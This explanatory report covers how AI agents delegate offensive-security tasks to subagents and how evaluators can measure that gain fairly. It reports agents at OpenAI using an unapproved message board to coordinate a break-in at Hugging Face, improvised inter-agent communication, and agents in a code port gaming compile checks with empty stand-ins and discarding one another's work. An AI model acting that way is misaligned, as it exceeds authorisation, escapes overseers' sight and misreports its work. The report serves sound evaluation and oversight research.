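# AI agents that delegate cyber tasks to subagents: capability, oversight and risk assessment

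## What agents, subagents and cyber evaluations are

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that the model can act, see the result and act again. Whereas a chatbot stops after answering a question, an agent working on a computer security task reads a file, runs a command and uses the output to choose its next command, sometimes for hours without human involvement. Some agents can also launch other agents, called subagents, give each of them part of the work and combine the results. Developers and governments test AI models for skill in computer security because the same skill can be used to find flaws for repair or attack. Many of these tests run a single agent, so they may not accurately measure what a model can do in use, when it can call on a dozen copies of itself.

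### How an agent works

The maintainers of a million-line appointment-booking program might use an agent to find its flaws before the next release. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) describes the loop such an agent runs. The model reads its memory and writes a response containing an action, such as a command that searches the login code for unchecked input. The surrounding software runs the command, then adds the response and the command's output to the memory for the next turn. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit the tester has set.

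The scaffold is everything in this loop except the model: the tools, the memory, the instructions and any means of launching other agents. It affects test scores. When Zhang and colleagues gave their agents a more flexible terminal, and separately gave them web search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than with the plain scaffold and GPT-4o did worse. Both models are long out of date, but a test still measures a model and its scaffold together. If the scaffold has no tool for launching agents, the test ordinarily won't measure how well the model delegates.

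### Why long tasks strain a single agent

A model's context window is the most text it can hold at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The smallest window among the models tested in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) was 200,000 tokens. If the booking program averages ten tokens a line, the whole program is ten million tokens, or fifty times that window. The agent therefore has to read it in pieces, and each piece has to fit in the window alongside the agent's notes and the output of its commands.

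When the context window fills up, scaffolds use compaction, which replaces earlier turns with a summary. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, the scaffold did this once the text passed 130,000 tokens, using a summary written by the model. Compaction lets the run continue far beyond the window, but some detail is lost. For example, the agent may leave an odd line in the login code out of its summary because it looks unimportant, then find a flaw in the payment code two hundred turns later that is dangerous only because of that line.

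Long runs are also expensive, for a reason that is easy to miss. At every step the model works from the history it has accumulated so far, so early material counts again and again. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, write the cost of a run of $T$ steps as

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} c(x_i)$$

where $c(x_i)$ is the cost of keeping step $i$ in the history. With 100 steps of 1,000 tokens each, the sum is 4.95 million tokens. Now suppose the job falls into two halves of 50 steps, and the second half needs only one result of 1,000 tokens from the first. Two agents with separate windows would spend 1.225 million tokens each, and carrying that one result through the second half would add 50,000, which makes 2.5 million in all. Yuan and colleagues prove that a split at such a link never costs more than the undivided run. The proof supposes that one knows the whole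 course of the work in advance, and it leaves compaction out of account.

An agent that starts with an empty context window needs a briefing. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) describes delegation as a tradeoff that increases the total number of tokens but shortens the longest single context. Trials by Yuan and colleagues on command-line tasks also found higher token use. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, three existing methods for dividing work among agents processed between 533 and 621 million input tokens, compared with 475 million for a single agent.

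Mistakes are another source of strain, because an agent builds on its earlier work. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warns in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) that errors compound in long-running agents. If the auditing agent decides in its first hour that the login code is sound, it will read the rest of the program on that assumption. More computing may not rescue such a run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, expects that past a certain point its extra spending only prolongs runs in which the model has already made a fatal error or taken a fruitless path.

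A single agent also works on only one thing at a time. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gives this as a reason for running several agents at once, since a large project has many separate faults that different agents could work on simultaneously. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found the same limit in work much like the booking example. When its engineers asked a general coding agent to find vulnerabilities in a body of code, the agent produced findings but did not cover the code meaningfully.

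### Three ways to run many agents

Several agents can work together on a job in more than one way, and reports of "multi-agent" results often leave unclear which one they mean. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, usefully sorts the options by who coordinates the work and whether the workers need to talk to each other.

In delegation, one agent assigns parts of its task to others and uses what they return. The agent in charge is the orchestrator, and the agents it launches are subagents. In the audit, the orchestrator might look over the structure of the booking program, assign one subagent to the login code, another to payments and a third to the code that imports files, and then work out whether a weakness in one part makes a weakness in another worse. Delegation can be technically very simple. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes an orchestrator with three kinds of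 action: acting on the environment itself, calling a subagent as it would any other tool, and finishing.

The subagent begins without the orchestrator's history, so it relies heavily on its instructions. Anthropic's engineers found that each subagent needed an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. Given only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. The orchestrator, in turn, normally receives a subagent's result without the steps that led to it. In Anthropic's system as of 2025, the orchestrator waited for a whole batch of subagents to finish and could not steer them while they worked. Newer designs allow more communication during a task. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li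 and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a subagent can contact the orchestrator mid-task and ask for changes to its working set-up.

In peer coordination, no agent is in charge, and the agents share information or divide the work among themselves. In Carlini's project, 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form machines can run. Each agent claimed a task by placing a small file in a shared folder so that the others would choose something else. Agents auditing the booking program could likewise each take the next unread part and post their findings where all could see them. The method depends on having separate tasks to claim. When Carlini's agents began compiling the Linux kernel, which is in effect one giant task, they all hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. They made progress again only after he rebuilt the test so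 that different agents could work on different files. People often call a large group of agents a swarm, whether or not it has a leader.

Independent parallel runs involve no communication. Five agents each audit the entire program, unaware of one another, and a person or a script gathers their reports. If one run has probability $p$ of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs finds it is $1-(1-p)^k$, so a 30% chance becomes 83% with five runs. This calculation assumes that the runs fail for unrelated reasons, so it probably overstates the benefit of running five copies of one model with identical instructions. The improvement comes from making more attempts with the same ability. None of the five agents gets further into the program than it would have alone, whereas an orchestrator with subagents might finish a job that no single run could.

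Software products sometimes mix delegation with peer coordination. In Claude Code, a user can turn on "agent teams", in which a lead agent assigns work and the members share a task list and message one another. According to Anthropic's documentation, when this feature is on, any subagent that the model names launches as a team member, so a team can form without anyone asking for one. Because the product's labels may be misleading, an evaluator has to check which agents launched which and what passed between them.

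### How evaluators test cyber ability

The most common test is a puzzle with a hidden flag, a secret string that the agent can get only by finding and exploiting a weakness in a practice system. Security professionals have long held "capture the flag" competitions with such puzzles, and Zhang and colleagues took 40 tasks from four of them. An agent scores one if it produces the flag and zero otherwise. The fastest human teams had needed between 2 minutes and almost 25 hours for these tasks. Without hints, the best models of 2024 solved only tasks that had taken those teams up to 11 minutes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles of a kind that no model could complete before April 2025.

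Other tests use real software with known flaws. The agent has to reproduce a flaw by triggering it, or exploit it. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that in Anthropic's own trials on CyberGym, a prominent example, Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Such tasks are closer to actual security work than puzzles are, but each still concerns a particular weakness and stops well short of a whole intrusion.

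A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which an agent attempts an attack from beginning to end. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that AISI moved towards ranges because flag puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems, and rarely included monitoring by a defender. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps.

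AISI says this result supports claims only about small, weakly defended networks, because its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. Current systems complete a fair part of the realistic attacks in *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges, but they miss hidden points of entry, vary a great deal from run to run and struggle with the long sequence of steps after first gaining access.

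The choice of test matters when evaluating delegation. A flag puzzle usually exercises one skill in a self-contained setting, which leaves little to delegate. A range has many machines, which suggests there is more work to divide, but later steps in an attack depend on what earlier steps obtained. Yuan and colleagues found that subagents tend to help when the parts of a task have few links between them, and that a single agent often does better when the parts depend closely on each other. It is not obvious from a range's size which of these cases applies.

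### What a single-agent score can miss

These scores help developers decide which safeguards a model needs. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter limits on who may use the model. If a test understates a model's ability, the developer may conclude that it is below the threshold and release it with safeguards meant for a weaker model. Evaluators therefore try to get a model's best performance, which is called elicitation. AISI, for example, has run cyber tests with internet access and without the developers' misuse filters.

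Test conditions such as the token budget can greatly change a model's score. This budget is the total amount of text that all the agents in a run may read and write, and serves as a measure of the computing used. A low score on a small budget may reflect the budget more than the model's ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task, in skilled human time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time on the institute's flag puzzles. For the leading models, this was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. No model completed "The Last Ones" with less than 30 million.

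It is harder to say whether leaving out subagents causes the same kind of error. McFadyen and colleagues expanded budgets, compacted the history and allowed repeated answers, but only within single-agent runs. There is some reason to expect delegation to improve performance further. On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, an orchestrator with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. But Anthropic's figures also suggest that its multi-agent systems use nearly four times as many tokens as its single agents, and on a separate test of web searching, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent with a bigger budget might therefore achieve much of the same improvement, and subagents might not help at all on tasks whose parts depend closely on each other.

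Evaluators therefore need to measure the gain from delegation, which is success with delegation minus success without it at the same total token budget. An evaluator who runs one agent and compares its score with a capability threshold in effect assumes that this gain is zero. The issue became urgent in July 2026, when agents being tested at OpenAI used a message board to coordinate a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that nobody had approved the message board.

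## Checking whether a model can delegate

Current frontier models can launch subagents when their scaffold includes a tool for it. OpenAI trains its frontier models to communicate through a multi-agent collaboration tool, according to its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. A model with this tool can decide to launch "a small number of subagent processes" and divide its work among them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company intends agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings, and turns on multi-agent features for "some fraction of samples". A model that has learned to delegate may therefore work alone in a particular test because the tester left the tool out.

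Launching a subagent takes a single tool call, so an evaluator learns little from seeing a model do it once. Useful delegation also requires good judgement about when to launch subagents, what to give them and how much to trust what they report.

### What developers document

OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for developers building on GPT-5.6, lists six actions an agent can take: create a subagent, send it a message, give it further work, wait for an update, interrupt it, or list every agent in the run. By default, three subagents can work at once, but there is no fixed limit on the total number of subagents or the layers of delegation. OpenAI's later guide for GPT-6 Astra sets the default at six, with all the agents working on the same files.

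Whether a model uses these actions depends partly on its instructions. OpenAI's *Subagents*, written for its programming agent Codex when GPT-5.5 was current, says that Codex launches subagents only on explicit request. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI offers developers two sample instructions. One forbids subagents unless the user asks for them, and the other tells the model to use them whenever parallel work would materially improve speed or quality. An evaluator could get opposite results from the same model depending on which instruction they use.

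Claude Code leaves more of the choice to the model. Anthropic says Claude uses a written description of each type of subagent to decide when to delegate. One built-in type, Explore, can only read files, and Claude uses it to search code. Anthropic also reports that Claude Fable 5 launches parallel subagents more readily than earlier models did. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* relays the company's claim that Claude Opus 5 delegates better without instructions to do so. These are a developer's statements about its own models, and a model can launch more subagents without delegating well. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted in March that coding agents widely supported subagents.

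### What delegation offers on a long task, and what it costs

The main advantage of using subagents is that each part of the work gets a fresh context. In its Codex guidance, OpenAI describes two problems with long sessions. One is context pollution, where test logs and search results bury the useful information, and the other is context rot, where performance falls as less relevant material accumulates. A subagent can read the logs and search results in its own context window and return a summary. In the audit of the booking program, the orchestrator's context would then contain the maintainers' requirements and a page of findings, but not the thousands of lines of search output that produced them.

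Several subagents can also search at the same time, for instance by each investigating a different possible cause of a failure. This mainly saves time. It improves the chance of success only if the time limit matters or if the subagents try approaches that a single agent would have skipped.

Each subagent can have instructions and tools that suit its job. For example, a security reviewer may be able to read files but not change them. A second agent can also check the first agent's work. Because it hasn't read the first agent's reasoning, it is less likely to adopt the same assumptions.

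The same separation also causes problems. Most Claude Code subagents load the project's standing notes when they start, but Explore skips them to save time and money, so it may miss a warning in those notes. The summary a subagent returns can omit details, as compaction can. Subagents can also duplicate each other's work or, like Carlini's agents, overwrite each other's edits, so OpenAI suggests starting with tasks that involve more reading than writing.

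Perhaps the most serious risk is that an orchestrator, which normally sees only a subagent's conclusion, may base the rest of the audit on that subagent's mistake. Extra layers of subagents make such mistakes harder to catch. By default, Codex doesn't let subagents launch their own subagents, and OpenAI warns that raising this limit can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of launching subagents. OpenAI offers all this as practical advice, without trial results, so it suggests what to test for but doesn't show how large the effects are.

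### Five steps and a small test for each

Delegation has five steps: deciding to delegate, dividing the task, briefing the subagent, checking what it returns, and merging the results into a new plan. An evaluator who looks only at the outcome of a whole task can't tell which step caused a failure. If a model got each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right in only 59% of runs ($0.9^5$).

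Testing the steps separately requires every agent's transcript, which the default display may not show. Claude Code shows a delegation as one row with the subagent's name and a short description of its task. OpenAI's live session record for GPT-6 Astra shows when an agent creates a subagent but can omit the messages between them. The evaluator has to retrieve each subagent's saved history separately.

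**Deciding to delegate.** A good orchestrator launches subagents when the work divides into separate parts that would take up too much of its own context window, and does short or closely linked work itself. Models can delegate too little or too much. One might read the entire booking program alone, so its transcript shows repeated compactions and no launches. Another might launch a subagent to read one settings file and write it a briefing longer than the file.

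To isolate this decision, the evaluator can write two tasks of equal length. In the separable task, the agent answers a question about each of twenty long, unrelated files. In the chained task, each file names the next one to open, so no agent can start on the seventh before someone has finished the sixth. The score is the difference between the two launch rates:

$$s = r_{\text{separable}} - r_{\text{chained}}$$

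A model that launches subagents in 18 of 20 separable runs and 2 of 20 chained runs scores 0.8. A model that always or never launches them scores zero, so a model can't earn credit just by launching subagents in every run.

**Dividing the task.** A good division covers the whole job with little unplanned overlap and keeps closely linked material together. A bad one might split the booking program by folder even though the login logic is spread over three folders, so that no subagent sees all of it. The evaluator can find this failure by comparing the files each subagent opened, because some files will appear in several transcripts for no good reason and others in none.

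An evaluator can test how well a model divides up work without running any subagents. The evaluator asks the model to divide a program into parts in writing, using a program whose internal links are already mapped. The evaluator then scores the share of files the division covers and the share of links that fall within a single part. A model could score perfectly on both by putting everything into one part, so the evaluator should fix the number of parts and cap their size.

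**Briefing the subagent.** OpenAI advises giving each subagent a clear question and an expected result. A bad briefing refers to "the problem we found earlier", which the subagent hasn't seen, or omits a restriction the user set at the start. The transcript then shows the subagent spending its first turns rediscovering what the orchestrator had already found, or answering a slightly different question.

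An evaluator can separate the quality of the briefing from the skill of the subagent by giving every briefing to the same subagent, with the same underlying model and tools. If the subagent succeeds less often with briefings from the model being tested than with briefings written by a person, the model's briefings are at fault. The evaluator can also include a restriction in the user's request, for example that the live payment server is off limits, and count how many briefings pass it on. In a cyber test, omitting the restriction is a safety failure as well as a briefing failure, because the subagent may attack a system it isn't authorised to touch.

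**Checking subagents' reports.** A good orchestrator checks a subagent's report before relying on it, for example by opening the file the report cites or rerunning the test that supposedly passed. It spends more effort on claims that the rest of the plan depends on. A bad orchestrator copies claims into its answer without checking them, and the missing check is visible in the transcript. A more basic mistake is to assume that a subagent has finished its task because a "wait" action has completed. OpenAI warns developers that it may not have.

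The evaluator can intercept the subagent's report and replace it with a false one, perhaps citing a line of code that does not exist or declaring a faulty module sound. Some runs should keep the true report, because otherwise a model that rejects every report would look careful even though it is repeating all the work it delegated. The evaluator should measure how often the model catches false reports and how often it rejects true ones.

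**Merging the results into a new plan.** If one subagent reports that the booking program's import code accepts names without checking them, and another reports that its login code trusts any name already in the database, a good orchestrator investigates the two findings together rather than listing them under separate headings and carrying on with its original plan. Evaluators can recognise a failure to do this in the transcript if the next round of assignments would have been the same whatever the subagents had reported.

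The evaluator can test this without running any subagents by giving the model a set of true reports that matter only in combination and asking what it would do next. A control set of unrelated reports identifies models that draw a connection every time.

These tests are all artificial, and a model that passes them may still delegate badly over a long run with a crowded context. They are most useful after a model fails a full task, when the evaluator wants to know whether better instructions might fix the problem.

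### Three findings that all get called delegation

When an evaluator reports that a model can delegate, the model may have delegated unprompted, when asked, or only within a division of labour that people had designed. These cases have different consequences, and evaluators can distinguish them by running the same task under three set-ups.

| Finding | What the model receives | What a success means |
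|---|---|---|
| Delegates unprompted | The task and a tool for launching subagents | Subagents may appear in ordinary use without anyone asking for them |
| Delegates when told to | The same, plus an instruction to use subagents | A user can get delegation by adding a sentence |
| Works inside a division designed by people | Fixed roles, parts and order of work | Someone has to design the division first, though others may reuse it |

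The difference between the first two rows matters more for oversight than for misuse. An attacker who wants subagents will ask for them, so a model that delegates only on request is hardly safer in an attacker's hands. Unprompted delegation matters for oversight because a supervisor expecting one agent may find several at work. Unprompted delegation also differs from the improvised communication that OpenAI found some models had learned in training, which happened even with the collaboration tool switched off.

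It is hard to establish that a model delegated unprompted, because the product it runs in may supply prompts of its own. When a developer enables multi-agent features for GPT-5.6, OpenAI automatically adds instructions for the orchestrator and its subagents. Claude Code's descriptions of its subagents are also a kind of prompt. Evaluators should publish all such text with their results. A test of Codex under its explicit-request rule would find no unprompted delegation, but that result would reflect the product more than the model.

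The second and third rows can also be hard to tell apart. In OpenAI's first example for GPT-5.6, the user asks for three agents to review a code change, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests. The model launches the subagents and reconciles their findings, but the user has already divided the work. A run like this tests briefing, checking and merging, but not the first two steps.

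A finding that a model works only inside a human-designed scaffold may not hold for long. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) points out that scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model cannot do alone, and that these become outdated as models improve. Evaluators should therefore repeat the test without the scaffold on each new model.

### A long task divided by a person: the Bun port

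Bun is a widely used program for running and building software written in JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a large group of agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in detail. Sumner discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. The translation took 11 days, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

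The agents worked in about 50 workflows, which were scripted loops in Claude Code. In a typical loop, one agent made a change, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. At the peak, 64 agents were running in four separate copies of the code. The reviewers saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and were instructed to assume it was wrong. One reviewer caught code that compiled without errors but released memory that another library was still using. Later, when the new code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, a workflow grouped them by component and file and divided them up.

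Sumner made the main decisions about how to divide the work. He chose to port everything at once and keep the original structure, then spent about three hours with Claude writing translation rules. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days he watched the workflows and read their output, and when something went wrong he usually had Claude change the loop instead of correcting the code by hand.

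Sumner had many problems to correct. About two minutes into the full run, agents began using version-control commands that set aside or discarded one another's unfinished work, so he had the workflow forbid those commands. Later, when he asked for all the components to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. At the end he confirmed that the tests were actually running, tried the program himself and merged the result. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an unofficial analysis of the project's history, attributes 88 of the several thousand recorded changes to Sumner's own computer, but this count doesn't measure how much he wrote himself.

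The new version passed Bun's full test suite on all six platforms before the merge. Sumner later counted 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. In July Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released Claude Code program, which runs on Bun, and this is some outside evidence that the port works. The work before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Of roughly 78 billion input tokens, 72 billion were repeat readings of stored text, which fits the earlier point that an agent's history is billed each time it is reread.

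The port belongs mostly in the third row of the table. Claude wrote and edited the workflows, but Sumner set the stages, the roles and many of the rules, so his account does not show whether the model would have found a workable way to divide the job by itself. He also did not compare the result with one agent doing the same job alone, so the port does not measure the gain from delegation.

The task was also unusually easy to check. The agents had the original program to copy from and a test suite with more than a million checks, so many mistakes showed up soon after an agent made them. An agent breaking into an unfamiliar network usually has neither, so a subagent's false report could mislead the others for much longer.

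## Designing a fair comparison between one agent and many

A group of agents usually processes more tokens than a single agent, makes more attempts, checks more of its own work and finishes sooner. Any of these could explain a better result, so an evaluator has to rule them out before crediting delegation. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, met a similar problem in late 2025. Its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on its hardest self-contained tasks rose from near zero to roughly 60% within a few months. The results came from different models in different scaffolds, so they cannot show how much the scaffolds contributed.

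### Five conditions to run

Suppose an orchestrator and its subagents may process 50 million tokens in total, while the usual test gives one agent 10 million. The evaluator runs the same tasks under five conditions, with the same model, starting information and tools, except for the tools used to delegate. The success rates in this table are invented to illustrate the comparisons.

| Condition | Total tokens | Success | What it isolates |
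|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, standard budget | 10 million | 20% | The starting point |
| One agent, the whole group's budget | 50 million | 45% | Extra computing, when compared with one agent on the standard budget |
| Five independent parallel runs | 5 × 10 million | 50% | Repeated attempts, when compared with one agent on the standard budget |
| A model free to delegate | 50 million | 55% | Delegation, when compared with one agent on the whole group's budget |
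| A division of labour fixed by people | 50 million | 65% | The quality of the model's own division, when compared with the model free to delegate |

A careless evaluator would compare the model that is free to delegate with the single agent on the standard budget, and announce a gain of 35 percentage points. But 25 of those points appear as soon as a single agent gets the larger budget. The gain from delegation at a total budget of $B$ tokens is

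$$G(B) = S_{\text{delegation}}(B) - S_{\text{single}}(B)$$

where $S$ is the success rate and $B$ includes the briefings and reports. In the invented results, $G$ is 10 points.

Delegation beats the five independent runs by only 5 points. This smaller difference matters because someone with a short script can launch five copies of an agent and keep whichever flag comes back, getting a large part of the benefit without delegation. The evaluator should report both differences. The independent runs are a fair baseline only if it is easy to tell a successful run from a failed one, which a flag makes automatic. In the audit of the booking program, five runs would return five lists of suspected flaws, and the work of sorting real flaws from false ones should count toward the budget.

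A division of work fixed by people is harder to set up fairly, because the plan can give away part of the solution. If the person who writes it knows which machine is vulnerable and assigns a subagent to that machine, the subagent has received a hint. *AgentCyberRange* reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded on its network intrusion tasks 31.7% of the time with no hints, 32.5% when told the layout of the network, and 46.3% when also told about specific weaknesses. A plan that divides the work by area of the network therefore probably gives little away, but one that identifies specific weaknesses could by itself produce most of a 15-point gain that would be wrongly credited to delegation. It is safer to have someone who hasn't seen the solutions write a single plan for a whole class of tasks.

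A model that is free to delegate may choose not to. The evaluator should keep runs without delegation in the average and report the share of runs in which the model launched subagents. If the evaluator drops the runs without delegation, the rest will come mostly from tasks that looked easy to divide, while the single agent's score will still cover every task.

A fair comparison also needs a good scaffold for the single agent. If an evaluator spends a month refining the orchestrator's instructions and an afternoon on the single agent's compaction, part of the multi-agent system's measured gain will come from the extra tuning.

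### Why time and money belong beside tokens

A single agent and a group of subagents can use the same number of tokens at very different costs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists prices per million tokens of $8 for new input, $0.40 for cached input (text the system has recently processed and stored) and $40 for output. Suppose a single agent uses 50 million tokens, made up of 45 million cached input, 4 million new input and 1 million output. This costs $90. Subagents start with new contexts and write reports, so a group might use the same total as 30 million cached input, 17 million new input and 3 million output. This costs $268, almost three times as much.

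The difference can also be reversed if the orchestrator gives routine work to a cheaper model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper model also made less progress, so a group that mixes models would need its own row in the table of conditions.

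Elapsed time matters because defenders may be able to respond before an attack finishes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations should find and fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days. Suppose a group of agents succeeds as often as a single agent at the same token budget but finishes in a fifth of the time. The formula gives a delegation gain of zero, even though the group is more dangerous because defenders have less time to respond.

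Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) is a good example of reporting all three quantities. It gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, a range AISI built to be harder than "The Last Ones", as 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. That is about $2.30 per million tokens, far below the price of uncached input, so most of the tokens were probably cached. GPT-6 Astra's medians on the same range were 42.6 hours and $429.

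A time limit can bias the comparison in favour of the group. *AgentCyberRange* limits each attempt to two hours. On the intrusion tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 92 minutes and the slowest model averaged 111. A single agent with five times as many tokens would therefore have run out of time long before it could use them all, while five agents working at once could have done so. The evaluator should let the single agent continue until it exhausts its budget or gives up, and then report how many runs succeeded within two hours, eight hours and a day.

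Measuring the gain from delegation at several token budgets also helps. Briefings use up much of a small budget, so delegation might hurt performance at 5 million tokens and improve it at 100 million. Single agents also keep improving with more tokens. In earlier tests, about 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until it increased the agents' budgets.

### Gains that repetition, checking and speed can explain

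**Repetition.** In the invented figures, each run has a chance $p$ of 20% of succeeding. If the runs were independent, the chance that at least one of $k = 5$ succeeds would be $1-(1-p)^k$, or 67%, but the table shows only 50%. Weaknesses shared by the runs can cause such a shortfall. Suppose that on half the tasks the model lacks an idea it needs and always fails, while on the other half each run has a 40% chance. The average for one run is still 20%, but five runs succeed at least once on only $0.5 \times (1-0.6^5)$, or 46%, of the tasks.

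The same thing happens with real results. GPT-5.5's average success rate of 31.7% on the intrusion tasks would imply 68% for three independent attempts, but at least one of three attempts succeeded on only 43.9% of targets. Some targets were easy for the model and others close to impossible. That alone can produce a shortfall this large, so the result doesn't mean that the attempts interfered with one another. The evaluator should estimate $p$ for each task separately, because using an average across tasks in the formula will overstate what repetition achieves.

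The formula also holds $p$ constant, but $p$ falls when the evaluator divides a fixed budget among more runs. If five runs split 100 million tokens equally, each gets 20 million, which is below the 30-million minimum for "The Last Ones" in AISI's tests. All five would probably fail, even with a model that often succeeds on the full 100 million.

An agent that checks each step and retries failures can be much more likely to complete a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each step works 90% of the time, failures are independent, and one failed step ends the attack. The attack then succeeds with probability $0.9^{32}$, or 3.4%. If the agent checks each step and tries once more when it fails, each step works with probability $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$, and the attack succeeds with probability $0.99^{32}$, about 72%.

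When a multi-agent system has one subagent carry out each step and another check it, the gain from checking is not evidence for delegation, because a single agent can also check its work and retry. To measure what a separate checker adds, the evaluator has to require the same checks from the single agent and count the tokens those checks use.

The 72% figure also assumes that the check catches every failure, that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, and that a failed attempt does no harm. These assumptions often fail in practice. If the check catches only half the failures, the chain succeeds 16% of the time. If the check is perfect but the second attempt works only half the time, perhaps because the step is harder than it looked, the chain succeeds 19% of the time. On a real network, a failed attempt may crash the service or alert a defender, making a retry impossible.

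**Speed.** If a fraction $f$ of the work can be split among $n$ workers and the rest has to happen in order, the job finishes at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

times sooner, a result known as Amdahl's law. With 80% of the work split among ten workers this is $1/0.28$, or about 3.6. Even unlimited workers could not do better than 5. Applied to the median Zero Energy run, a speed-up of 3.6 would reduce 15.4 hours to 4.3, but the 80% is only an assumption, as nobody has published how much of that attack could be split.

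The formula assumes that the parts are equal in length, the workers are equally fast, and briefing, waiting and merging take no time. If those activities add 5% of the original running time, ten workers are only 3 times as fast as one. The formula also assumes that the group does the same work as the single agent. A group that searches several places at once may find a way in early and skip work that the single agent would have done, which could let it beat the limit.

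### Choosing tasks that can be divided and tasks that can't

An evaluator can make delegation look good or bad by choosing the tasks. Subagents tend to help more with separate targets than with long chains of dependent steps, so a comparison should include both. The evaluator should record beforehand which tasks they expect to benefit. If delegation helps with separate targets but makes no difference on long chains, division of labour is a plausible explanation. If it helps equally with both, the more likely cause is something the group does on every task, such as extra checking.

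According to AISI, the 32 steps of its cyber range "The Last Ones" run in sequence across four sections of a network of about 20 machines, starting after the attacker has gained entry. Subagents could examine several machines at the same time, but most of the work has to be done in order because, for example, they couldn't use a password before finding it. In the latest results, from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also became the first model to complete AISI's other range at the time, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts.

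Small changes in reliability have large effects on a chain this long. If all 32 steps were equally reliable and independent, each step would need to be 96.3% reliable to complete the range 30% of the time, and 98.4% reliable to complete it 60% of the time. A group that made each step 2 percentage points more reliable could therefore double the completion rate without splitting any of the work.

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Delegation cannot raise a success rate of 100%, so with either Astra model this range could show only savings in time or money. GPT-5.6 Sol has room to improve, but the evaluator learns very little if it scores zero under every condition. A comparison is most informative on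 tasks that a single agent sometimes solves.

*AgentCyberRange*, built at Fudan University, has tasks of both kinds. Its web tasks contain 110 known flaws in 15 real applications, and agents found fewer of the deeper ones. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of flaws two interactions from the starting page and 11% of those six away. Subagents that each explored a different part of an application might reach more of the deeper flaws. The intrusion tasks use eight simulated networks of 15 to 23 machines, of which only three to six are on the intended route. Agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness, and subagents could share that search. They would help less with the route itself. In one task that no model solved, the agent had to find login details in a company wiki, use them to open a source code repository, and find a new flaw in that code.

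Some test networks have a simulated defender that reacts to repeated failed logins or noisy searches. These networks are especially useful for judging delegation, because ten agents searching at once may set off more alarms than one, and a network without a defender would not show that difference.

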